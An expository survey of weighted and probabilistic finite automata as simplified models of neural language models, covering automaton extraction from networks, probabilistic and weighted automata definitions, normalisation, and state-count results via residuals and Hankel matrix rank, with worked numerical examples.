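# Weighted and probabilistic automata as models of neural sequence models

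## Why can an accept-or-reject automaton not describe a language model?

Weighted and probabilistic automata are finite-state machines that compute a number for every sequence of symbols they read. Researchers use them as simplified models of neural sequence models, which are neural networks that process text, code and other sequential data. A trained network stores what it has learned in a large number of numerical parameters, and reading them gives little idea of how the network will behave on a new input. An automaton consists of a list of states and a table of transitions between them. If a small automaton behaves much as the network does, people can examine and calculate with the automaton instead.

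The most familiar automata only accept or reject a sequence, without computing a number. Researchers have extracted automata of this kind from neural networks since the 1990s. However, most sequence models in use today are language models, which output probabilities.

### Language models and the networks behind them

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, or tokens, and a string is a finite sequence of them. Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, define a language model as a probability distribution over all the strings of an alphabet. There are infinitely many strings, so no model can store this distribution as a list. Instead, the model supplies a next-token distribution for any prefix: the probability of each symbol that could come next, together with the probability that the string ends there. A special end symbol, which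 does not belong to the alphabet, carries that last probability. The probability of a whole string is then a product, for example:

p(ab) = p(a) × p(b | a) × p(end | ab)

Here p(b | a) is the probability of b after the prefix a. The definition also requires that generation eventually stops with probability one, since otherwise the probabilities of the finite strings would not sum to one.

A recurrent neural network reads a string one symbol at a time and keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, as its memory of the prefix. The simplest version, the Elman network, updates the hidden state by h′ = σ(Uh + Vx + b), where h is the old hidden state, x is a vector representing the current symbol, U, V and b are trained parameters, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Another matrix turns the hidden state into one score for each symbol, including the end symbol. The softmax function then converts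 the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. A recurrent network is therefore a kind of state machine, but its states are vectors of real numbers, and the number of states it can reach may be unbounded, as Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) point out in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*.

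A transformer, the architecture of today's large language models, has no single running memory of this kind. It represents every symbol of the prefix as a vector and revises these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step compares the vector at one position with those at other positions and mixes in information from the ones that match best. A language model masks out later positions, so the vector at each position depends only on the symbols up to that point. The last step resembles that of a recurrent network. As *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the model typically applies a linear map and a softmax to the vector at the last position to produce the next-token distribution.

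### Deterministic finite automata and their extraction

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has an alphabet, a finite set of states, one initial state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. It accepts a string if reading the string from the initial state ends in an accepting state, according to the standard definition in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026). Consider the strings over the alphabet {a, b} that contain an even number of a's. Two states suffice, with "even" as the initial state:

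| State | Next state after a | Next state after b | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | odd | even | accept |
| odd | even | odd | reject |

On the string abaa, the automaton moves from even to odd, stays at odd, returns to even and ends at odd, so it rejects. It needs only these two states for strings of any length. It is also minimal, meaning that no DFA with fewer states recognises the same set of strings, because a one-state machine would have to either accept every string or reject every string.

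Extraction began with networks trained as yes-or-no classifiers. Researchers typically labelled strings by whether a known DFA accepted them, trained a recurrent network on the labels, and then tried to recover a DFA from the network. Eyraud and Ayache (2020), in *Distillation of Weighted Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks using a Spectral Approach*, trace the first attempt to Giles and colleagues in 1992. The procedure that grew out of this work has three steps, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) set out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. First, researchers run the network on many strings, record its hidden states and group them into clusters, which become the states of the automaton. Second, for each cluster and symbol, they count which clusters the network moves to and keep the most frequent transition. Third, a standard minimisation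 algorithm merges states that accept exactly the same continuations. The procedure depends on what *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls the "clustering hypothesis", that the hidden states of a well-trained network should fall into separate regions corresponding to the states of some DFA.

Early methods formed the groups by cutting each coordinate of the hidden state into equal intervals. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of coordinates; two intervals per coordinate give 2⁵⁰ groups for 50 coordinates. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried this on networks that had learned languages with ten-state DFAs. After 1,000 seconds the extraction was still incomplete, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.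 Their own method, which queries the network on chosen strings, produced automata within 30 seconds. These mostly had 10 or 11 states and agreed with their networks on more than 99% of test strings.

People wanted such automata partly so that they could inspect models. Wang and colleagues mention credit scoring and medical diagnosis as fields where a model needs validation before anyone uses it. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) extracts DFAs for formal checking. Extraction can also expose errors that ordinary testing misses. Weiss and colleagues report a network that recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, their extraction found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. People also wanted automata for their speed, since an automaton processes a symbol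 by looking up a table entry, while a network must multiply matrices. In some of the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the extracted DFA was also more accurate than its source network on long strings.

### What a verdict leaves out

According to Eyraud and Ayache, the main drawback of this line of work is that people rarely train recurrent networks as yes-or-no classifiers and mostly train them as language models. An accept-or-reject label for a string omits most of what a language model computes.

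Take two models over an alphabet with the single symbol a. After every prefix, the first model adds another a with probability 1/2 and otherwise stops. The second adds another a with probability 1/4 and otherwise stops. Both models give nonzero probability to every string of a's, so a DFA cannot distinguish them. Yet the string of ten a's has probability (1/2)¹⁰ × 1/2, or about 0.0005, under the first model and (1/4)¹⁰ × 3/4, or about 0.0000007, under the second. The first probability is nearly 700 times the second.

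A language model with a softmax output gives every string positive probability, as Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) note in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*. The exponential of any finite score is greater than zero, so every symbol, including the end symbol, has positive probability after every prefix, and a string's probability is the product of these probabilities. The minimal DFA for "strings with positive probability" is therefore a single accepting state that returns to itself on every symbol. This DFA is the same for every softmax language model over a given alphabet, including an untrained one with random parameters.

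Svete and Cotterell observe exceptions, since a score of minus infinity yields a probability of exactly zero, and sparsemax, an alternative to the softmax, can also output zeros. But the usual training objective discourages zeros. The loss on an observed word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) argue in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that models therefore place a little probability on every word.

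Accepting only the strings whose probability exceeds some threshold fails because the probabilities of all strings sum to one, so at most 1,000 strings can have a probability of 0.001 or more. In the first model above, that threshold accepts strings of up to eight a's and rejects all longer ones, although the model gives each additional a the same probability. A threshold on each next-token probability avoids this problem but still discards differences in probability that training is meant to get right. With a cut-off of 0.05, a word with probability 0.9 and a word with probability 0.06 are both accepted, but the loss (in natural logarithms) when the word occurs is about 0.1 for the first and 2.8 for the second.

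A theorem about which strings an automaton accepts may not carry over to the probabilities it assigns. Yang and colleagues examine a restricted class of automata that cannot count in cycles, which excludes the even-number example above. Within this class, nondeterministic automata, where one symbol may lead to several next states, recognise the same sets of strings as deterministic ones. When the automata have real-valued weights, however, the nondeterministic kind can express more.

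### Learning the truncated support

There is a good argument for the DFA, because people often generate text without sampling from the full next-token distribution. Instead, they apply a truncation rule, which sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Other rules drop every token below some probability threshold. Truncation makes many strings impossible, and the set of strings that remain possible, called the truncated support, can be described by accepting or rejecting each string.

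Hewitt and colleagues (2022) describe a language model, in an idealised form, as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform smoothing distribution that training adds as a precaution. If so, the small probabilities on bad tokens are a by-product of training, and truncation approximately recovers the words that the true distribution allows.

Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, ask whether one can learn a DFA for this set from the model's outputs alone. Generated strings are all positive examples, which are not enough by themselves. If the true set contains only strings of 1s, every example also fits a DFA that accepts all strings of 0s and 1s. But at every prefix, one can also see which next symbols survive truncation and whether the string may stop. These labels rule out the larger set in the example,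 because 0 never survives. They prove that if a minimal target DFA accepts at least one string, then any different minimal DFA gives different labels to some string that the target accepts.

Learning a DFA can be computationally hard even when the learner has enough information. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that learning DFAs efficiently from randomly drawn labelled strings remains as hard as breaking standard cryptographic schemes such as RSA. Their proof adds one symbol to each string so that all but one of the extra labels become uninformative. Letting the learner choose which strings to ask about is not sufficient either. Suppose the target set consists of all strings with a secret ending of length m. Over two symbols there are 2ᵐ possible endings, every prefix can still lead to acceptance, and each question eliminates only a few candidates.

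The difficulty disappears if the learner can also ask the model to complete a given prefix, which language models do naturally. The paper adds this type of query to L*, a classical algorithm for learning DFAs by queries, and proves that the extended algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of states, the desired accuracy and the length of the completions. With high probability, the resulting DFA has all labels right on nearly all strings the model generates. The proof assumes that some DFA recognises the support exactly.

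In experiments, the authors trained small transformers on 11 languages whose minimal DFAs have between 2 and 86 states. For languages of balanced brackets with limited nesting, about 100 generated strings were enough to recover the correct automaton, while L* without the extra labels failed even with 1,000. Another of the languages was Parity, the set of binary strings with an odd number of 1s, which is essentially the two-state example above with accepting and rejecting states swapped. All 1,000 strings sampled from the transformer were correct, but the algorithm extracted a DFA with 26 states instead of 2, which showed that the model's support differed from the target. The authors used the larger automaton to list 1,000 strings on which the model should be wrong, and it was wrong on 987. With only 100 generated strings, however, the algorithm returned the two-state automaton and missed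 the problem.

They also applied the method to two language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters that read text byte by byte. They prompted each model with a description of one of five simple languages and some examples, and restricted its output to the relevant symbols. The extracted DFAs got every label right on 94% to 100% of new strings. For Parity, the DFA extracted from the 7-billion-parameter model had 39 states and matched the model on 98.1% of strings, whereas the correct two-state DFA matched it on only 2.7%. The method can therefore describe a model's behavior even when the model has not learned the intended rule.

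These results make a reasonable case for studying the truncated support, but they depend on the truncation rule. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 increased the number of wrong strings in the DFA for one of the simplest languages, repetitions of "10", from 2 to more than 500 for the smaller model. A rule can also remove good continuations. Hewitt and colleagues show that when a document starts with "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 as the next word, so top-p sampling with p = 0.95 removes every other name.

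Scale is another obstacle. On a language with two types of brackets, which the large models handled poorly, the algorithm had found more than 1,000 states without reaching a consistent automaton. Its running time also grows with the size of the vocabulary, and an ordinary language model has tens of thousands of tokens. Many of these tokens are fragments of words, so the same text can correspond to several token sequences, and a DFA over tokens is not directly a DFA over text. A finite automaton may also be unable to recognise the support of a large model.

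Even a perfect DFA for the truncated support would contain no probabilities. In the Parity experiment, the automaton yielded hundreds of strings that the model wrongly allows, yet none of these errors appeared in 1,000 samples, so they are presumably rare. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know how rare, and the DFA cannot provide this. The smallest remedy is to keep the states and transitions but replace the accept-or-reject label at each state with a next-token distribution. As Yang and colleagues note, the result is a weighted deterministic automaton, and it assigns a probability to every string.

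## What are weighted and probabilistic automata, and how do they score a string?

With made-up next-token distributions in place of its verdicts, the even-number automaton might look like this:

| State | On a | On b | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0.2, go to odd | 0.5, stay at even | 0.3 |
| odd | 0.6, go to even | 0.4, stay at odd | 0 |

The automaton scores a string by multiplying the probabilities of the transitions it follows from the initial state, then multiplying by the stopping probability of the state where the string ends. For aba this gives 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.0144. The string abaa ends at odd, where the stopping probability is zero, so its probability is zero. The automaton still rules out every string with an odd number of a's, but it gives a probability to each of the others.

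This is a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA). PDFAs are a special case of weighted finite automata, which may have several transitions for the same state and symbol and may use any real numbers as weights.

### Weighted finite automata

A weighted finite automaton (WFA) has an alphabet and a finite set of states. Each state has an initial weight and a stopping weight. Each transition from one state to another on a given symbol has a weight, which is zero if the transition does not exist. A path for a string is a sequence of states that the automaton can pass through while reading it. The weight of a path is the product of the initial weight of its first state, the weights of its transitions and the stopping weight of its last state. The value of a string is the sum of the weights of all its paths.

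Dupont, Denis and Esposito (2005), in *Links between probabilistic automata and hidden Markov models*, give a small example with two states:

| State | Initial weight | Stopping weight | Transitions on a | Transitions on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | to 1: 0.2; to 2: 0.5 | to 2: 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | to 1: 0.4 | to 2: 0.1 |

Three paths for the string ab have nonzero weight:

- 1 → 1 → 2 has weight 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.008.
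- 1 → 2 → 2 has weight 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.010.
- 2 → 1 → 2 has weight 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.024.

The value of ab is therefore 0.042.

Listing paths soon becomes impractical. With n states, a string of length m can have up to nᵐ⁺¹ paths, so even a two-state automaton can have more than two quadrillion paths for a string of 50 symbols. Matrices give the same sum with far less work. Let α be the row vector of initial weights and β the column vector of stopping weights. For each symbol σ, let A(σ) be the matrix whose entry in row q and column r is the weight of the transition from q to r on σ. The value of a string w = w₁w₂…wₙ is then

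f(w) = α · A(w₁) · A(w₂) ··· A(wₙ) · β

For ab, we start with α = (0.4, 0.6). Multiplying by A(a) gives (0.32, 0.20), multiplying by A(b) gives (0, 0.084), and multiplying by β gives 0.042, as before. After each symbol, each entry of the vector is the total weight of all paths that reach the corresponding state on the prefix read so far. The automaton stores only this vector about the prefix, and the number of operations grows linearly with the length of the string.

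The formula uses only addition and multiplication, so the weights can come from any semiring, not just the real numbers. A semiring is a set with an addition and a multiplication that obey the usual rules of arithmetic, except that subtraction and division may be impossible and the order of multiplication may matter. The values "true" and "false" form a semiring, with "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication. With these values, a path is true if it starts at an initial state, uses only existing transitions and ends at an accepting state. A string is true if at least one of its paths is true. This is how an ordinary nondeterministic finite automaton accepts strings, and a DFA is a special case.

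Another semiring keeps ordinary multiplication but replaces addition with the maximum, so the value of a string is the weight of its best path. For ab, this is 0.024. Vidal, Thollard and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilistic Finite-State Machines*, remark that in good practical models a few paths close to the best one often account for most of a string's probability, so the best path can serve as an approximation. In this example, the best path accounts for only 57% of the probability of ab.

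Denis and Esposito point out in *Rational stochastic languages* that a real-valued automaton with no negative weights can be turned into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the strings whose original value was nonzero. Every nonzero weight becomes "true" and every zero becomes "false". With negative weights this can fail, because a string may have several paths whose weights cancel.

### Probabilistic automata

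A probabilistic finite automaton (PFA) is a WFA in which all weights are non-negative, the initial weights sum to one, and the outgoing transition weights and stopping weight at each state together sum to one. The example from Dupont and colleagues is a PFA. Its weights at state 1 (0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2) sum to one, as do those at state 2 (0.5, 0.4 and 0.1).

Under these conditions, the automaton can generate strings by a procedure that Vidal and colleagues describe. It starts in a state chosen at random according to the initial weights. At each state, it either stops or takes one of the outgoing transitions, each with probability equal to its weight. When it takes a transition, it outputs the transition's symbol, moves to the next state and repeats the process. The value of a string is the probability that the automaton generates it. Svete and Cotterell note that the stopping weight has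 the same role as a language model's end symbol.

The three conditions do not guarantee a probability distribution over strings. If a state returns to itself on a with probability 1 and stops with probability 0, its weights sum to one, but the procedure never finishes after reaching it. Dupont and colleagues prove that the values of all strings sum to one exactly when every reachable state has a path to a state with a positive stopping weight. This condition is sufficient because, in an automaton with n states, there is some chance of stopping in fewer than n steps from any reachable state. The probability of continuing for n steps is therefore at most some number c below one, and the probability of continuing for kn steps is at most cᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. Denis and Esposito include this requirement in their definition of a PFA, and the rest of this discussion assumes it.

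A PDFA is further restricted to one start state, with initial weight 1, and at most one next state for each state and symbol. Every string then has at most one path, so the sum over paths reduces to a single product. The prefix determines the state, which determines the next-token distribution. Weiss and colleagues regard this as the main similarity between PDFAs and recurrent networks, since a recurrent network also moves deterministically from state to state and produces one next-token distribution at each.

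PFAs are closely related to hidden Markov models, which researchers have used for decades in speech recognition and biological sequence analysis. A hidden Markov model moves at random between unobserved states, and at each state it emits an observed symbol drawn from that state's distribution. It becomes a PFA if the transition from state q to state r on a symbol gets the probability that q emits the symbol times the probability that q moves to r.

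Dupont and colleagues prove that probabilistic automata and hidden Markov models generate the same distributions over finite strings, provided that the hidden Markov models have stopping probabilities. Without stopping probabilities, a hidden Markov model defines a separate distribution over strings of each length. The equivalence lets researchers apply learning methods developed for one type of model to the other.

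The names of these automata differ between papers. Denis and Esposito call WFAs "multiplicity automata", while Svete and Cotterell call a PFA a "PFSA" and a PDFA a "DPFSA". Vidal and colleagues, who try to organize the definitions in their survey, call a PDFA a "DPFA".

### The two-source example

Suppose that a fair coin decides which of the previous section's two models, with continuation probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, produces a string of a's, and that an observer sees only the string. Denis and Esposito use this distribution as an example, and a PFA with two states generates it:

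| State | Initial weight | Loop on a | Stopping weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| quarter | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

No transition connects the two states, so the coin flip settles the state for the whole string. Every string has two paths, one for each source. In matrix form, A(a) has 1/2 and 1/4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The values of the three shortest strings, with ε standing for the empty string, are:

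| String | Running vector (half, quarter) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ε | (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8 |
| a | (1/4, 1/8) | 1/8 + 3/32 = 7/32 |
| aa | (1/8, 1/32) | 1/16 + 3/128 = 11/128 |

In general, a string of n a's has the value ½ · (½)ⁿ · ½ + ½ · (¼)ⁿ · ¾.

The running vector also yields next-token probabilities. Dividing it by the sum of its entries gives the probability of being in each state after the prefix. After one a, this is 2/3 for half and 1/3 for quarter, so the probability of another a is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 5/12. It was 3/8 before the first symbol, and it is 9/20 after aa. Each further a makes half more likely, so the probability rises towards 1/2 without reaching it. The PFA represents this change in its running vector, but a PDFA can represent it only by moving to a different state, which affects how many states it needs.

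The example remains nondeterministic even when it is given a single start state. Dupont and colleagues show how to do this for any PFA by adding one new state. Here the new state stops with probability 5/8, moves to half on a with probability 1/4, and moves to quarter on a with probability 1/8, so the first a can still lead to two different states.

Nondeterminism also makes reading slower. A PDFA reads a symbol by table lookup, as a DFA does, and adds only one multiplication. According to Vidal and colleagues, the time a PDFA takes to score a string is proportional to the string's length and does not depend on the number of states. A WFA or a nondeterministic PFA must multiply its running vector by a matrix for each symbol, which takes time proportional to the number of transitions. With 100 states and all possible transitions, it performs 10,000 multiplications per symbol. Weiss and colleagues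 give this as one reason for extracting PDFAs rather than WFAs from networks. The difference matters less if most transitions are missing, and even a WFA of this size needs little computation compared with a network with millions of parameters.

### Two meanings of "probabilistic automaton"

The term "probabilistic automaton" originally meant a machine, introduced in Rabin's *Probabilistic Automata* (1963), that receives a string as input and moves at random between states while reading it. One practical motivation was that circuits designed to be deterministic behave randomly when components malfunction. For each state and input symbol, the probabilities of the possible next states sum to one. The value of a string is the probability that the machine is in a designated final state after reading it. Rabin then chose a threshold, which he called a cut-point, and accepted the strings with values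 above it and rejected the rest.

One of Rabin's examples reads strings of 0s and 1s and has two states, a start state s₀ and a final state s₁. On a 1, the machine moves from s₀ to s₁ with probability 1/2, and if it is already in s₁, it stays there. On a 0, it moves from s₁ to s₀ with probability 1/2, and if it is already in s₀, it stays there. The strings 1, 11 and 111 have acceptance probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. Each is the probability that the machine ends in s₁ when given that particular string. They are not probabilities from a distribution over strings, because these three already add up to more than one. Rabin used this machine to show that, for some cut-points, no DFA accepts the same set of strings as this machine.

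The PFA defined above follows a different model, which *Localising Stochasticity in Weighted Automata* (Agarwal and Thakkar, 2026) attributes to Azaria Paz's 1971 book on probabilistic automata. In Paz's model, each state has a single probability distribution over all symbols and stopping, so the automaton generates strings instead of receiving them. Computer scientists call Rabin's model "reactive" and Paz's "generative".

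Both machines are WFAs and score strings with the same matrix formula, but they differ in which weights must sum to one. In Rabin's model, each row of each matrix A(σ) sums to one. In Paz's model, each state's stopping weight plus all the entries in its row, added across the matrices for every symbol, sum to one.

Research on extracting automata from language models uses Paz's generative automata because each state gives a next-token distribution, as a language model does after each prefix. Rabin's automata assign no probabilities to input symbols, so they have no equivalent of a next-token distribution. They would better match a classifier that reads a string and outputs the probability of "yes". Theorems about Rabin's automata do not automatically hold for generative ones.

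### Local and global normalisation

The conditions on a PFA are local, since we can check them by adding up the weights at each state. A WFA can be a language model without meeting these conditions. It only has to meet a global one, that the values of all strings are non-negative and sum to one.

For example, an automaton can have a single state with initial weight 1, a loop on a with weight 1/2 and stopping weight 1. The strings ε, a, aa and so on then have the values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Their sum, called the total mass, is 2. Changing the initial weight to 1/2 halves every value, so the total mass becomes 1 and the automaton is a language model. The loop and stopping weights still sum to 3/2, so they are not next-token probabilities. Stopping and continuing are equally likely after every prefix, even though the stopping weight is twice the loop weight.

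To find the true probabilities, one needs to know how much value lies ahead of each state. Let d(q) be the sum of the values of all strings when the automaton starts at state q with initial weight 1. Agarwal and Thakkar call d the completion vector. If M is the sum of the matrices A(σ) over all symbols, d satisfies the equation

d = β + M · d

because the automaton either stops at its current state or takes a transition and continues from the next one. In the one-state example this reads d = 1 + d/2, so d = 2. The total mass of the automaton is Z = α · d.

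Agarwal and Thakkar prove that any WFA with non-negative weights and a finite total mass becomes a PFA after a simple rescaling, once one has removed states that lie on no path from a start to a stop. The new weights are:

- initial weight of q: α(q) · d(q) / Z
- transition weight from q to r on σ: A(σ)(q, r) · d(r) / d(q)
- stopping weight of q: β(q) / d(q)

Each new transition weight is the share of the value ahead of q that comes from paths starting with that transition. The new weights at each state q sum to one, because their sum is the right-hand side of the equation for d(q), divided by d(q). Along a path, the factor d(r) from entering a state r cancels the factor 1/d(r) from leaving it or stopping there, so the only remaining change is a division by the total mass Z. The PFA therefore gives every string its old value divided by Z, and if Z was already one, the values do not change.

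In the one-state example, the stopping weight falls from 1 to 1/2, while the loop keeps its weight of 1/2 and the initial weight remains 1. This gives the source that continues with probability 1/2. A two-state example shows how rescaling changes transitions. The start state has a stopping weight of 1 and a transition on a, with weight 1, to a second state that can only stop, with weight 3. The automaton therefore gives ε the value 1 and a the value 3. Since d is 3 at the second state and 1 + 3 = 4 at the start, the transition's new weight is 1 × 3/4 = 3/4. The stopping weights become 1/4 at the start state and 3/3 = 1 at the second state. The new automaton generates ε with probability 1/4 and a with probability 3/4.

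The total mass is finite exactly when the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below one. The strings of length n have a combined value of α · Mⁿ · β, and the spectral radius determines whether the powers of M shrink fast enough for the sum over all lengths to converge. With a single state, the spectral radius is the total weight of the loops. A loop of weight 1/2 therefore gives a finite mass. If the loop and stopping weights are both 1, every string of a's has the value 1, so the mass is infinite.

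The construction also extends to WFAs with infinite mass. Agarwal and Thakkar first divide every transition weight by a number ζ slightly greater than the spectral radius, which makes the mass finite, and then rescale as before. The value of any string w is then the product of ζ to the power of its length, a constant, and the probability of w under a PFA. In this sense, every WFA with non-negative weights and a positive spectral radius consists of a growth rate, a scale and a probability distribution. When the spectral radius is zero, the mass is already finite.

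Denis and Esposito had already proved that every distribution computed by a WFA with non-negative weights can also be computed by a PFA. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves the same equivalence with a technique called weight pushing and explains why it matters for language models. Any distribution over strings can be described as a set of next-token distributions, but in general there is no reason to expect a finite number of states to produce them all. For a WFA with non-negative weights, a finite number is enough. Agarwal and Thakkar (2025), in *Stochastic Languages at Sub-stochastic Cost*, had also obtained a weaker form, in which the weights at each state sum to at most one. Their 2026 theorem adds an explicit algorithm that preserves the number of states and runs in time of order n³ + n²k for n states and k symbols.

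The theorem depends on the weights being non-negative. With negative weights, the total cannot be reliably inferred from the sums at individual states. Agarwal and Thakkar give the example of a single state with initial weight 1, a loop of weight 2 and a stopping weight of −1. The weights at the state sum to one, yet the values of ε, a and aa are −1, −2 and −4, and the total diverges to minus infinity. The rescaling can also fail, because positive and negative values ahead of a state may cancel, making d(q) zero and the division impossible.

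No cleverer rescaling could remove this restriction, because some WFAs with negative weights compute genuine probability distributions that no PFA can generate. Denis and Esposito construct one over the alphabet {a, b}:

f(w) = (number of a's in w − number of b's in w)² / (2 · 4ˡ), where l is the length of w

All values are non-negative and sum to one. A WFA can compute them by using a negative weight to lower the difference whenever it reads a b. The value is zero exactly when the string has as many a's as b's. No PFA can generate this distribution. If one did, replacing its nonzero weights with "true" would give a finite automaton that accepts exactly the strings with unequal numbers of a's and b's. No such automaton exists, because it would have to track a difference that can grow without limit.

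The theorem therefore does not cover every automaton that researchers extract from networks. Spectral extraction, which builds a WFA by linear algebra, can produce negative weights and even negative string values. It is not guaranteed to produce a probability distribution, which Weiss and colleagues cite as another reason to prefer PDFAs.

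## How many states does a distribution need in each kind of automaton?

The set of strings a DFA must accept determines how many states it needs. Two prefixes are equivalent if, for every string w, either both prefixes followed by w belong to the set or neither does. A DFA must be in different states after two prefixes that are not equivalent, because from the same state it would accept the same continuations. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* presents, a DFA for the set exists exactly when there are finitely many classes of equivalent prefixes, and the minimal DFA has one state for each class. In the even-number example, the two classes are the prefixes with an even number of a's and those with an odd number.

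This rule has two counterparts for distributions over strings. The size of a PDFA depends on how many different distributions over continuations can arise, while that of a WFA depends on how many of these are linearly independent, which can be a much smaller number.

### Residual distributions and PDFAs

The residual distribution after a prefix u is the distribution over continuations that remains once u has appeared. It gives a continuation w the probability

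p(uw) / p(u…)

where p(u…) is the total probability of all strings that begin with u. The source that always continues with probability 1/2 has only one residual, because its future looks the same after every prefix. The even-number PDFA has two, since the string can end immediately after an even number of a's but not after an odd number.

Denis and Esposito prove that a PDFA can generate a distribution exactly when the distribution has finitely many residuals. Since the prefix determines the state in a PDFA, there cannot be more residuals than states. Conversely, if there are finitely many residuals, one can build a PDFA with one state for each. A state's stopping weight is the probability that its residual gives to the empty string. Its transition on a symbol is weighted by the probability that the continuation begins with that symbol, and leads to the state for the residual after that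 symbol. No smaller PDFA can generate the distribution, because every PDFA that does so needs at least one state per residual.

Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, state the rule in terms of next-token distributions, which a language model supplies. They treat two prefixes as equivalent if the model's next-token distributions agree after both prefixes and continue to agree whenever the same continuation is added to both. The definition includes continuations because a difference may appear only several symbols later. They prove that equivalent prefixes remain equivalent when the same symbol is added to both, so each class has a single successor for each symbol, as a deterministic automaton requires.

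The n-gram models common before neural language models belong to the PDFA class. An n-gram model predicts the next symbol from only the last n − 1 symbols. With an alphabet of k symbols, it therefore has at most 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ residuals, one for each possible history, including the shorter histories at the start of a string. A trigram model (n = 3) needs at most seven states over two letters and about 2.5 billion over a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

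Some small PDFAs are not n-gram models for any n. The even-number PDFA stops with probability 0.3 after a long run of b's, but with probability 0 if a single a came before the run. An n-gram model gives the same stopping probability in both cases once the run is longer than its window.

In the two-source example, each additional a shifts the odds from quarter to half, the source that continues with probability 1/2, so the residual changes:

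| Prefix | Probability that the source is half | Probability of another a |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1/2 | 0.375 |
| a | 2/3 | 0.417 |
| aa | 4/5 | 0.450 |
| aaa | 8/9 | 0.472 |
| aaaa | 16/17 | 0.485 |

After n a's, the probability of another a is 1/2 − 1/(4(2ⁿ + 1)), which is different for every n. The distribution therefore has infinitely many residuals, so no finite PDFA generates it exactly, although a PFA with two states does.

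### The rank of the Hankel matrix

The Hankel matrix of a function f on strings is an infinite table with a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix. The entry in row p and column s is f(ps), the value of the two joined together. For the two-source example, the corner of the table looks like this:

| | ε | a | aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ε** | 5/8 | 7/32 | 11/128 |
| **a** | 7/32 | 11/128 | 19/512 |
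| **aa** | 11/128 | 19/512 | 35/2048 |

Many entries repeat, because the same string can split into a prefix and a suffix in several ways. When f is a probability distribution, each row is the residual after its prefix, multiplied by the total probability of strings that begin with that prefix.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of linearly independent rows, meaning rows of which none is a sum of multiples of the others. The first two rows above are independent, because the determinant of the top-left 2×2 block is not zero:

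5/8 × 11/128 − (7/32)² = 55/1024 − 49/1024 = 6/1024

The third row equals 3/4 of the second row minus 1/8 of the first, and every later row is the same combination of the two rows before it. Every 3×3 submatrix therefore has determinant zero, and the whole infinite matrix has rank 2.

Balle, Panangaden and Precup (2015), in *A Canonical Form for Weighted Automata and Applications to Approximate Minimization*, state the general theorem that some WFA computes f if and only if the Hankel matrix of f has finite rank, and that the smallest such WFA has as many states as the rank. Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020), in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, credit this result to Carlyle and Paz (1971) and Fliess (1974). Denis and Esposito give an equivalent version, which they trace to Schützenberger (1961) and Fliess.

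To see why the rank cannot exceed the number of states, suppose that a WFA with n states computes f. Write A(p) for the product of the transition matrices along the string p. The value of ps then splits into two factors:

f(ps) = [α · A(p)] · [A(s) · β]

The left factor is the running vector after the prefix. The right factor lists, for each state, the value the automaton gives s when it starts reading from that state. The left factors form the rows of a matrix P, the right factors form the columns of a matrix S, and the product PS is the Hankel matrix. P has n columns and S has n rows, so every row of the Hankel matrix is a linear combination of the n rows of S. The prefix affects the value of the string only through the n entries of the running vector.

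For the other direction, suppose that the rank is n, and choose n prefixes p₁, …, pₙ whose rows are independent. Every other row is then a combination of these rows. One can read off a WFA with n states as follows:

- The initial weights are the coefficients that express the row of the empty string in terms of the chosen rows.
- The weights of the transitions from state i on a symbol σ are the coefficients that express the row of pᵢσ.
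- The stopping weight of state i is f(pᵢ).

This automaton computes f because, for every suffix s, the i-th entry of A(s) · β equals f(pᵢs). The stopping weights make this true for the empty suffix. If it is true for s, it is true for σs, since row i of A(σ) combines the rows of the chosen prefixes into the row of pᵢσ. The initial weights then combine these entries into f(s).

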